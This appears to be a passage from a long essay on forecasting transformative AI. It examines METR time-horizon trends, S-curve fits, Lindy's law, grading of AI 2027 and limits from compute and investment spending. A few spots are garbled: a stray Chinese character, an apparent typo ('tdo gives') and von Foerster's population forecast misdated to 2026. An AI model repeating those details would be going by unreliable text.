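| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

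The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the later dates forecast in December 2025 mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to anything the forecasters had observed since April. The forecasts from August onwards assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The November change was a response to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent. They now put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Several simple extrapolations gave dates for the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.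 Their main model, restricted to runs that matched the new estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

The forecasters published quickly and said their modelling might contain mistakes. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting. A forecast that moves this far after one report on one company is not a stable extrapolation of a long trend, although the forecasters may be right to move it.

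### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave enough figures and dates for its creators, the AI Futures Project, to check it against events. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how fast each quantity changed in reality and in the story. By early 2026, progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story, averaged across categories of prediction. The average across the 15 individual predictions was 75 per cent, but seven of those concerned computing power.

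The results varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, below the predicted 85. METR's 80 per cent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph published with it, which contained an error.

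By August, the project's overall estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent. At 75 per cent of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

These grades are decent evidence that the forecasters could roughly predict how fast the metrics would move, but much weaker evidence about the threshold. In the early 2026 grading, time horizons were roughly on schedule, but the speed-up of AI research was well behind, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how large it had been at the start. By November, METR's estimate put the speed-up five months ahead of the story. If the forecasters are still unsure how much the systems of 2025 sped up research, they can hardly be sure what effect a one-month horizon would have.

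### Economic thresholds

Economic measures come closest to the definition of transformative AI. Some forecasters use a tenfold acceleration in the growth of world output as a criterion. If output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, this would mean growth of about 30 per cent, which would double output every two years and eight months. But output has not begun to accelerate, so forecasters have no trend towards this threshold to extrapolate.

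In December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the world economy's entire output, around the end of 2031. The forecasters called this extrapolation slightly silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. They still gave the method some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work, but they did not know what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

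A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* suggested a more modest test of whether revenue from AI programming is about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. This is easier to picture, but revenue depends on prices as well as ability. If competition made AI programming very cheap, AI could replace most programmers while earning much less than they had. Revenue could also rise without any new ability if companies sold more of an existing service.

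### From ability to economic effect

In Naam's analysis of company data from 2026, AI systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and the ECI were 41 and 33 times longer, a gap of a little over five doublings, and his data suggest that the gap is widening.

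The effect can shrink again between finishing a task and finishing a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match. One possible reason is that programming is only part of making software. Suppose that writing code takes 36 per cent of the work on a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The total work falls to

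0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, so the same team can produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the team could produce only 56 per cent more. On these assumptions, an automated coder would have a fairly small effect on the software industry until AI could also do the testing, design and negotiation with customers.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader version of this argument. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to rearrange buildings, production lines and jobs around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially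 where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require evidence of safety. In another essay that year, they concluded that no threshold of capability would bring sudden effects. If they are right, the third premise fails even if forecasters can measure capability perfectly.

One reply is that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Revenue gives this some support, since forecasters surveyed about 2025 underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against judging adoption by how many people have tried a product, because many use it only occasionally. Revenue is a better measure, but it measures what customers spend rather than how much more they produce.

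Another reply is that the AI Futures Project's first milestones do not require the rest of the economy to change. An AI company can use a new system in its own research before anyone else has access to it, so slow adoption elsewhere is a poor reason to expect slow progress in AI research. The company would still need new chips, data centres and experiments, which take time however good its software is.

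An AI system as capable as the best experts could help to redesign the factories that use it, write their software and train their staff, which electric motors could not do. The historical delay might therefore be much shorter for such a system than for the AI tools of 2026. But greater capability alone would not make customers trust the system or legislatures change the law, and neither METR's time horizon nor the ECI measures how long those changes would take.

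## Whether past data can show that a plateau is coming

The argument's fourth premise is that the curve will continue until it reaches the threshold. Sceptics often reply that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. This is true of anything that depends on limited resources, but it undermines a forecast only if the curve levels off below the threshold, and we can't infer from it when the curve will level off. A forecaster might hope to estimate the date by looking for the first signs of slowing growth in past data.

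### When the bend becomes visible

Suppose that a metric really follows an S-curve with a ceiling of L, and that a forecaster has fitted an exponential to its early values. If the exponential stands at E on some date, the metric's true value, x, satisfies

1/x = 1/E + 1/L

The table shows how the two curves separate if the early doubling time is 131 days, the figure METR found for 2023 to 2025 on its newer tasks.

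| Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | S-curve, as a share of the ceiling | Exponential too high by a factor of | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1.1 | 14 months before the inflection point |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 | 4 months before |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | At the inflection point |
| 200% | 67% | 3 | 4 months after |
| 400% | 80% | 5 | 9 months after |

Even at the inflection point, the gap is only a factor of two. Kwa (2026), in an article for METR on the metric's limitations, writes that the error bars on a time horizon have historically been about that wide in each direction, and are wider for the newest systems. Comparisons between systems are a little more precise, and several low results in a row would be better evidence than one, but convincing evidence of a bend would probably not arrive until some months after the inflection point.

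The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. Suppose METR measures a new system at 5 hours. If the exponential predicted 5 hours 30 minutes, the formula gives a ceiling of 55 hours. If it predicted 5 hours 3 minutes, the ceiling is 505 hours, and if it predicted 5 hours, there is no ceiling. METR cites this instability as a reason it doesn't fit an S-curve to its own series.

A statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compares four possible curves for the growth of ability, on a scale where a straight line means an exponentially growing time horizon. All four fit METR's results about equally well, but their average forecast dates are very different.

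| Growth of ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates seem to assume a calendar month of about 730 hours rather than a working month of 167. After Kwa pointed out that METR also had results for older systems, the author added them, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. The power law can bend towards slower or faster growth, and when fitted to the data it bent towards faster growth. This is slight evidence against a gradual slowdown having already begun, and much weaker evidence about whether there is a ceiling at a higher level.

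### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the bend toward a plateau might already be visible. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 systems that METR had counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

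This result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured the curve's errors. They minimised the squared errors in the raw horizons, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every system. For example, if one curve puts GPT-4 at 10 minutes when METR measured 5, and another puts GPT-5 at 164 minutes when METR measured 137, the errors are 5 and 27 minutes. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts about 30 times as much. With logarithms, the GPT-4 error would count about 14 times as much, because it is a factor of two and the GPT-5 error is only 20 per cent.

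With raw horizons, then, the shape of the curve depends on a handful of the newest systems. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. This difference doesn't clearly favor the S-curve. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of zero would also be off by only 5 minutes for that model, and the recent measurements are not accurate to anywhere near 5 minutes. METR's interval for o3, for example, is more than two hours wide.

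One argument for giving recent systems more weight is that they probably resemble the next ones more than GPT-2 does. But METR's estimates of their horizons are also the least precise in minutes. Ge and colleagues concede that comparing their curve with METR's isn't fair, because the two were fitted to minimise different errors. They also had too few systems to set any aside for a test.

### Several S-curves multiplied together

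Their other model has a more interesting story behind it. It splits a system's time horizon into two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base ability comes from training on large amounts of data. The reasoning ability comes from the extra training that reasoning models receive, and is zero for other systems. Each follows its own S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues fitted this model and estimated that the base curve's inflection point was on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's on 6 June 2026. In this model, base ability had begun to level off at about the time reasoning models appeared, and reasoning ability kept the total growing.

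The base curve's inflection point lies within the data, but the reasoning curve's comes more than six months after the newest system. That later point had to be inferred from the left-hand side of an S-curve, using at most seven reasoning models. METR considers this kind of estimate too unstable to make.

They also proved a theorem about what happens when many such technologies multiply one another's effects. Take k technologies, each following a standard S-curve, σ, with inflection points spaced α apart (α must be at least 2):

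f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time. Before time 0, the product grows like e^(kx), a plain exponential. Between the first and last inflection points it is roughly

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

and afterwards it levels off. The proportional growth rate in the middle period is k − x/α, which is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet levelled off. With three technologies and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time lengthens to about six months once one technology has levelled off, and to a year once two have. When the last one levels off, growth stops.

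By the theorem, a fixed set of technologies gives growth that keeps slowing. The common claim that stacked S-curves add up to an exponential therefore holds only if new technologies replace the old ones at about the rate at which the old ones level off. Ge and colleagues also conclude that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether more are coming. Past time horizons cannot settle this, because a method nobody has invented yet has not affected them.

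The history of the field gives mixed evidence. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the landmarks that led to today's language models: networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind current language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. The gaps are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. Judging by the last three, another advance should come soon, but the first shows that an advance can take decades. The list may also make recent landmarks look too close together, because it was drawn up in 2026 and nobody knows yet which of them people will still consider landmarks in 2060.

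### How the fitted curves compare with later models

Ge and colleagues show their S-curve's ceiling only on a graph, but it is easy to estimate because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The systems nearest that point were o3, released in April 2025, and Grok 4, released in July. tdo gives their horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, so the ceiling should be about twice that, between 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

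On 19 December 2025, about seven weeks before the paper came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its graph with a higher horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Ge and colleagues left this figure out. Including it might well have moved the inflection point, but it would not have refuted them, because its interval stretched from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR measured it on the newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent, so the ceiling should also be raised, to roughly five hours, for a fair comparison. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, and Barry's lowest estimate of its horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes. Its horizon was therefore probably well above the ceiling, but a very sceptical reader could still argue that it was close.

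That reading became much harder to defend by November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a METR update which found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal takes this from a report in *The Information*, and METR estimated the lengths of many of the new tasks instead of timing people on them. But a 40-hour horizon is about eight times the adjusted ceiling, and errors in the estimates would have to be enormous to close that gap.

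The two-part model did better for a while, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 before levelling off. METR's long-run trend, which doubles every 207 days, put the horizon at about 13 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A working week is three times as long, so both the forecast that levelled off and the slow exponential it was meant to challenge were too low.

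Ge and colleagues said they aimed to highlight the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to establish a forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right to be cautious, and their point about fragility is sound. But they were less careful in their abstract, where they stated that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. Their analysis shows at most that another curve also fits.

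At least one other person expected a plateau at about this level. A commenter in the discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* had bet Kokotajlo that time horizons would level off before eight hours but, after seeing Opus 4.5's result, expected to lose.

### Forecasts that levelled off too early

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander treats the S-curve, or sigmoid, of Ge and colleagues as the worst of three examples. He accepts that trends end, as the one in aircraft speed did, but objects that forecasters tend to put the bend at whatever moment they make the forecast.

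Another example is solar power. Alexander reproduces a chart by A. E. Hoekstra in which a series of official projections each show new installations levelling off or falling, while actual installations keep climbing. He attributes the projections to a "World Energy Organization", but WEO stands for *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. The agency's main scenarios have generally assumed that governments would do little beyond the policies they had already adopted or announced, so the scenarios were not pure forecasts. This partly excuses the agency, but not readers who used the scenarios to predict how much solar power people would build. The climb was also less regular than Alexander suggests. Yearly installations barely grew in 2012 and again in 2018, and either pause could have been mistaken for the top of an S-curve.

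The remaining example is the set of United Nations projections that Alexander shows for countries with falling birth rates. Each new edition shows the decline slowing from that year on, but the real rate keeps falling. A birth rate cannot fall below zero, so the decline must eventually flatten. South Korea's rate did rise slightly in 2024, after reaching 0.72 children per woman the year before. The UN forecasters also had in mind several European countries where birth rates had partly recovered from earlier lows. In that respect they were taking an outside view, but they選 picked a reference class that did not fit.

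Alexander chose his three examples because they were wrong, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail. Someone with the opposite sympathies could collect forecasts that missed a slowdown, such as von Foerster's extrapolation of world population to infinity in November 2026. *Beyond S-curves* provides broader evidence for Alexander's narrower claim that people are bad at predicting when growth will start to slow. In its comparison, fitting a ceiling sometimes made forecasts far worse.

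Forecasters can better predict a plateau if they know what causes the trend. Alexander gives the example of an epidemic, in which infections also follow an S-curve. Health officials who know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate the ceiling long before growth slows. For AI, forecasters know a fair amount about the cost of data centres, much less about how long researchers will keep finding new methods, and very little about why larger models keep getting better.

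### Lindy's law

Alexander recommends Lindy's law to someone who claims no such knowledge. The rule is that a process should last about as long again as it already has. He gives the example of a sign beside a geyser that shows when it last erupted. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another one within the hour seems likely. If it was 100,000 years ago, a visitor is very unlikely to have arrived in the final hour of the wait.

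To turn this into numbers, suppose that a trend has lasted A years and will last T years in total, and that the forecaster has arrived at a random moment in its life. The fraction that has already passed, A/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than A + s, which means that A/T is greater than A/(A + s). The probability of that is

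P = 1 − A/(A + s) = s / (A + s)

This is almost the same formula as Laplace's rule, with years in place of trials. Alexander starts the trend in 2019, so it is seven years old in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22 per cent, which is the figure he gives.

He also says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. Setting P to one half gives s = A, so the trend has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years. The mean is infinite, because it is the sum of the chance of survival, 7/(7 + s), over all future years, and that chance shrinks too slowly for the sum to be finite. A mean of seven years would require a distribution with a thinner tail. In the simplest one, the chance of survival is the square of 7/(7 + s), and the chance of an end within two years rises to 40 per cent.

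The range of outcomes is also very wide. The trend has a 90 per cent chance of continuing for another four months to 133 years or so, which is between a nineteenth of its present age and 19 times that age.

The answer also changes with the year in which the trend is supposed to have started.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Even chance of ending by | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
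| 2012, when AlexNet made deep learning popular | 14 years | 2040 | 12% |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 years | 2035 | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 2033 | 22% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 20 months | Early 2028 | 54% |

Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary date, and there are reasons to choose each of the others. If METR's doubling time did shorten in 2024, the current trend is less than three years old, and the long period of earlier progress was part of a different trend.

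### Objections to using the rule for trends

Lindy's law gives absurd answers for many things, such as that a woman of 100 will live to 200. The usual reply is that the law is for cases where people know nothing, and they know a great deal about human lifespans. Alexander asks anyone who rejects the law to say what knowledge they are using instead. This is a reasonable demand, but ignorance about a trend doesn't make it likely that the lifetimes of trends fit the law. Whether they do is a factual question about past trends, and it cannot be answered from the cost data that Nagy and colleagues collected, because they left out every series shorter than ten years.

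Forecasters also study trends because they have become famous, so they don't encounter them at random times. Fads are most famous near their end. METR published its graph only after six years of data had fallen along a line, and most readers saw it even later. If trends tend to become famous late, the rule overestimates the time left. The size of this bias is hard to estimate for AI, because people have been drawing trend lines for it since Moravec's first forecasts.

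A more awkward problem is that Lindy's law does not specify how to measure a trend's age. The choice matters because a trend may use far more resources in the second half of its life than in the first. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about 3.6-fold a year. If a forecaster measures the trend's age by all the computation used so far, the median forecast is that it will end when that total has doubled, which takes only about six and a half months at the recent rate of growth. Lindy's law gives no reason to prefer a forecast of seven years to one of six and a half months. Someone who thinks that money or electricity will stop the trend has a reason to measure its age by the amount of money or electricity used, and someone who expects it to last as long as researchers keep having ideas might count researchers' working years.

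Alexander applies the rule to the time before a trend changes shape, which can also mean speeding up, or slowing down and then continuing. *METR Time Horizons* says that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It expects this because developers have been rapidly raising the share of computation they use for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and cannot keep doing so for much longer. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports for November still amounts to tenfold growth a year. Even if growth slowed to threefold a year, that would be far from a plateau. The 22 per cent therefore covers several outcomes, and the chance of a plateau within two years should be lower.

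Despite these problems, the rule can give a rough probability for the fourth premise. The chance that a trend of age A will still be running after s more years is A/(A + s). The trend that began in 2019, with a doubling time of 207 days, would reach a one-month horizon on METR's tasks in April 2028, and on tasks where horizons are 100 times shorter in January 2032. Counting from May 2026, the rule gives it a 79 per cent chance of lasting until the earlier date and a 55 per cent chance of lasting until the later one. If the trend instead began in September 2024 and has a doubling time of 89 days, it would reach the same levels in January 2027 and August 2028, with chances of 71 and 43 per cent. The start date therefore matters less than the table suggests, because the younger trend is steeper and does not need to last as long.

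## Whether heavy investment makes a plateau less likely

Lindy's law suits people who know nothing about what drives a trend. But forecasters know that AI has progressed partly because companies have spent more every year on chips, electricity and researchers. Many conclude that a plateau is unlikely. AI has improved steadily for years and investment is still rising, so something would have to go wrong for progress to stop now.

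Sceptics see the same heavy investment as a warning sign. If each improvement costs more than the one before, progress may have been steady only because spending grew exponentially, and that growth can't continue for ever.

To choose between these arguments, a forecaster needs to know what happens to a technology when investment in it grows more slowly or stops growing. Computer chips and aircraft provide some evidence.

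### Research effort and the density of chips

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 per cent a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell to an eighteenth of what it had been, a decline of 6.8 per cent a year. Even on the paper's narrowest measure of research spending, it fell to an eighth. The paper found similar declines in research on crop yields and in more than 85 per cent of the firms in its sample.

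Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this finding is hardly surprising. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first, and there is no reason to treat the two as equal achievements. The objection is fair, and Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But forecasters who extend a straight line on a logarithmic axis are predicting exponential growth, so the narrower finding is the relevant one for their forecasts.

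The trend lasted for over 40 years even though returns were falling the whole time, so diminishing returns alone don't show that a trend is about to end. It is also possible to estimate what would have happened if the industry had frozen its research effort in 1971. In a standard economic model, research gets harder as the technology improves:

growth rate = constant × effort / density^β

Growth stayed at 35 per cent while effort rose by 6.8 per cent a year, which makes β equal to 6.8/35, or 0.19. With effort frozen, the growth rate after t years would have been

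35% / (1 + 0.068t)

By 2014 the annual growth rate of chip density would have fallen to about 9 per cent, with density doubling every eight years instead of every two. Chips would have become about 1,100 times as dense since 1971, compared with over three million times at a steady 35 per cent. Growth would have slowed drastically, but density would not have levelled off at any point.

### Clock speed and aircraft speed

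Besides density, chips can be measured by clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles a second in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion in 2004, so the speed doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate it would have passed 600 billion by 2024, but Intel's fastest desktop chip that year reached 6.2 billion.

The cause was heat. Smaller transistors had needed less voltage, which let engineers raise the speed without overheating the chip. In the mid-2000s they could hardly lower the voltage further, because too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. Instead of raising the speed, they used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Bloom and colleagues mention the shift from speed to energy efficiency only in a footnote, since it does not affect their measure.

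Clock speed plateaued in these years even though the industry's research effort kept rising. Whether computing as a whole had plateaued depended on the task. Programs that had to run their steps one after another came close to a plateau. AI was much less affected, because most of its arithmetic can run on many processors at once. Investment makes it likely that some measure of a technology will keep improving, since engineers turn to whatever still gives results, but that may not be the measure the forecaster extrapolated.

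Aircraft speed stopped rising for a different reason. The record for a jet aircraft, about 3,530 kilometres an hour, dates from 1976. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that several generations of engine had each improved, reached a limit and given way to the next, until nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop another. People could build something faster. The X-15 rocket plane had flown at over 7,200 kilometres an hour in 1967, though it did not qualify for the jet record because a bomber carried it into the air. But fast aircraft are noisy and burn a lot of fuel, and most passengers preferred cheap tickets. Concorde made its last flight in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

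Customers may have more reason to keep paying for better AI than for faster aircraft, because a more capable AI system can take over new kinds of work, while a faster aircraft only shortens the same journey. But investors are funding AI because they expect progress, and if a few expensive models disappointed them, they could withdraw the money that was supposed to prevent a plateau. High investment today is therefore weaker evidence of continued progress over the next decade than over the next two years, for which companies have already ordered many of the chips.

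### How long spending on AI can keep growing

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware after their first-quarter results. Not all of this is for AI. If their investment kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, over a fifth of current annual US GDP.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of what the investment buys. The total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The computation used to train notable models has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, although there are few data on models released since 2024. Training computation can grow faster than total computing power only while companies devote a rising share of their chips to a single run.

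Forecasters who expect limits around 2030 usually point to money, electricity and chip factories:

- AI companies still finance their spending mostly from investors rather than from sales. Cunningham and colleagues put typical growth in revenue at about threefold a year, which could pay for much more, but nobody knows how long that will last. They also cite a survey in which nine out of ten executives reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.
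- The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, drew about 946 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Suppose that the computing power of the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year and that chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year. By 2030 the site would need about 29 gigawatts, or 6 per cent of all the electricity the United States now uses.
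- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. It can meet some of the demand by making fewer chips for phones, but beyond that it has to build factories, which takes years.

Local opposition is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

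Epoch AI was fairly optimistic about these limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). It estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 10,000 times what GPT-4 used, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with electricity and chips as the tightest constraints. This is largely compatible with the view that growth will meet limits around 2030. Growth in computing power can also slow considerably before it stops. A company that cannot get enough electricity in one place can split a training run between several sites, and one that cannot afford to triple its spending can still increase it by half.

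Some earlier reports of a slowdown were premature. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, saw early signs that growth in the computation used for the largest models was slowing, and suggested that diminishing returns were reducing demand for ever-larger models. Given the investment planned for 2026, demand for computing power does not appear to be falling, though companies now use much of that power to run models rather than train them.

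### The difference between a slowdown and a plateau

CSET gives an example of diminishing returns. When the computing budget for a program-writing model rose from $10 million to $100 million, its pass rate rose from about 65 to 75 per cent. If the same trend continued, the pass rate would reach only 80 per cent at $1 billion and 90 per cent at $1 trillion.

Some of this apparent decline arises because percentages cannot exceed 100. When the pass rates are converted to log-odds, as in the ECI's equation, the step to $100 million adds 0.48 and the step to $1 billion adds 0.29. The three further tenfold steps to $1 trillion add an average of 0.27 each. After the first step, each tenfold increase in the budget brings roughly the same improvement, which still means sharply diminishing returns per dollar. CSET adds that people had already beaten these pass rates by using existing models more inventively.

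If every multiplication of resources adds a fixed amount of capability, capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed. The yearly gain is then

gain = k × ln(growth in computing power × gain from algorithms)

Suppose that computing power for training grows 5-fold a year and better algorithms make it go three times as far. Effective compute grows 15-fold. Now suppose that companies stop increasing their spending, and computing power grows only 1.4-fold a year because chips keep getting cheaper. If algorithms still improve threefold, effective compute grows 4.2-fold. The new pace, as a share of the old one, is

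ln(4.2) / ln(15) = 1.44 / 2.71 = 53 per cent

Exponential growth in spending has to end, as sceptics argue, but on these assumptions progress would then slow to about half its former speed rather than plateau. Even if computing power stopped growing altogether, better algorithms alone would keep progress at 41 per cent of its former speed.

A slowdown can still matter as much as a plateau to someone forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. If progress slows to half its pace, a threshold that was three years away becomes six years away, and many things could stop progress completely in the extra three years.

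### If better algorithms need more computing power

The calculation above assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to computing power. This may be wrong, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

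Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if experiments are the main constraint on finding better algorithms. They use an economic model like the one for chips, with computing power for experiments in place of researchers. After a period of adjustment, it gives

growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of computing power for experiments

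Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and the growth rates are logarithmic. When the growth of computing power halves, the growth of algorithms and the growth of METR's time horizon also halve.

In the example above, algorithms improved 3-fold while computing power grew 5-fold, so λ/β is ln 3/ln 5, or 0.68. When computing power grows only 1.4-fold, algorithms improve 1.26-fold (1.4 to the power of 0.68). The table applies each assumption to METR's time horizon, starting from a doubling time of 131 days and a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. For simplicity, the slowdown begins immediately. The last column is for work such as visual computer use, where horizons may be 100 times shorter.

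| Assumption | Yearly growth of effective compute | Pace of progress | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to a one-month horizon where horizons are 100 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 15-fold | 100% | 131 days | 3.7 years |
| Only computing power slows | 4.2-fold | 53% | 247 days | 7 years |
| Algorithms slow with it | 1.8-fold | 21% | 627 days | 18 years |

The bottom row is still not strictly a plateau, but anyone who had expected transformative AI within four years might well call it one.

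Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which its computing power grows at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown delayed the projected date of a one-month horizon at 50 per cent success from 2029 to 2033. At 80 per cent success the delay was seven years, because systems reach that milestone later and more of the wait falls in the slow period. These dates may be too late, since they extrapolate the 2019–2025 trend and horizons have grown faster since, but harder milestones should still be delayed longer.

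Their historical evidence is thin. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates, so they would have grown in proportion whether or not one caused the other. They also compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose with training computation roughly as their model predicts, with some levelling off at the top. But models in one family share the same algorithms, so this comparison supports only the link between training computation and horizons, not the claim that fewer experiments would slow progress in algorithms.

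Algorithms could also depend on computing power because an improvement may be worth little on a small computer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much extra computation the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

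Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, and developers better balanced a model's size against the amount of training data. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest models of 2023 and attributed 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured logarithmically, to these two changes. This is a very long extrapolation, because their own models had at most 29 million parameters. If it is roughly right, much of the progress that forecasters have credited to better algorithms was a further benefit of larger computers.

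Cunningham and colleagues show what an extreme version would look like:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is computing power and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. Under this formula, progress would reach a plateau once computing power stopped growing. They also offer a less worrying explanation of the evidence. Researchers who expect ever-larger computers have good reason to look for methods that work best on them, and they would look for other methods if computing power stopped growing. It has not yet stopped growing, so nobody knows how well that search would go.

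### AI systems that speed up AI research

Rising investment has paid for human researchers as well as chips, but AI systems now do part of the researchers' work. If they speed up the search for better algorithms, they could make up for slower growth in computing power. In the earlier example, if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, while computing power grew 1.4-fold, effective compute would grow 12.6-fold a year. Progress would continue at 94 per cent of its old pace.

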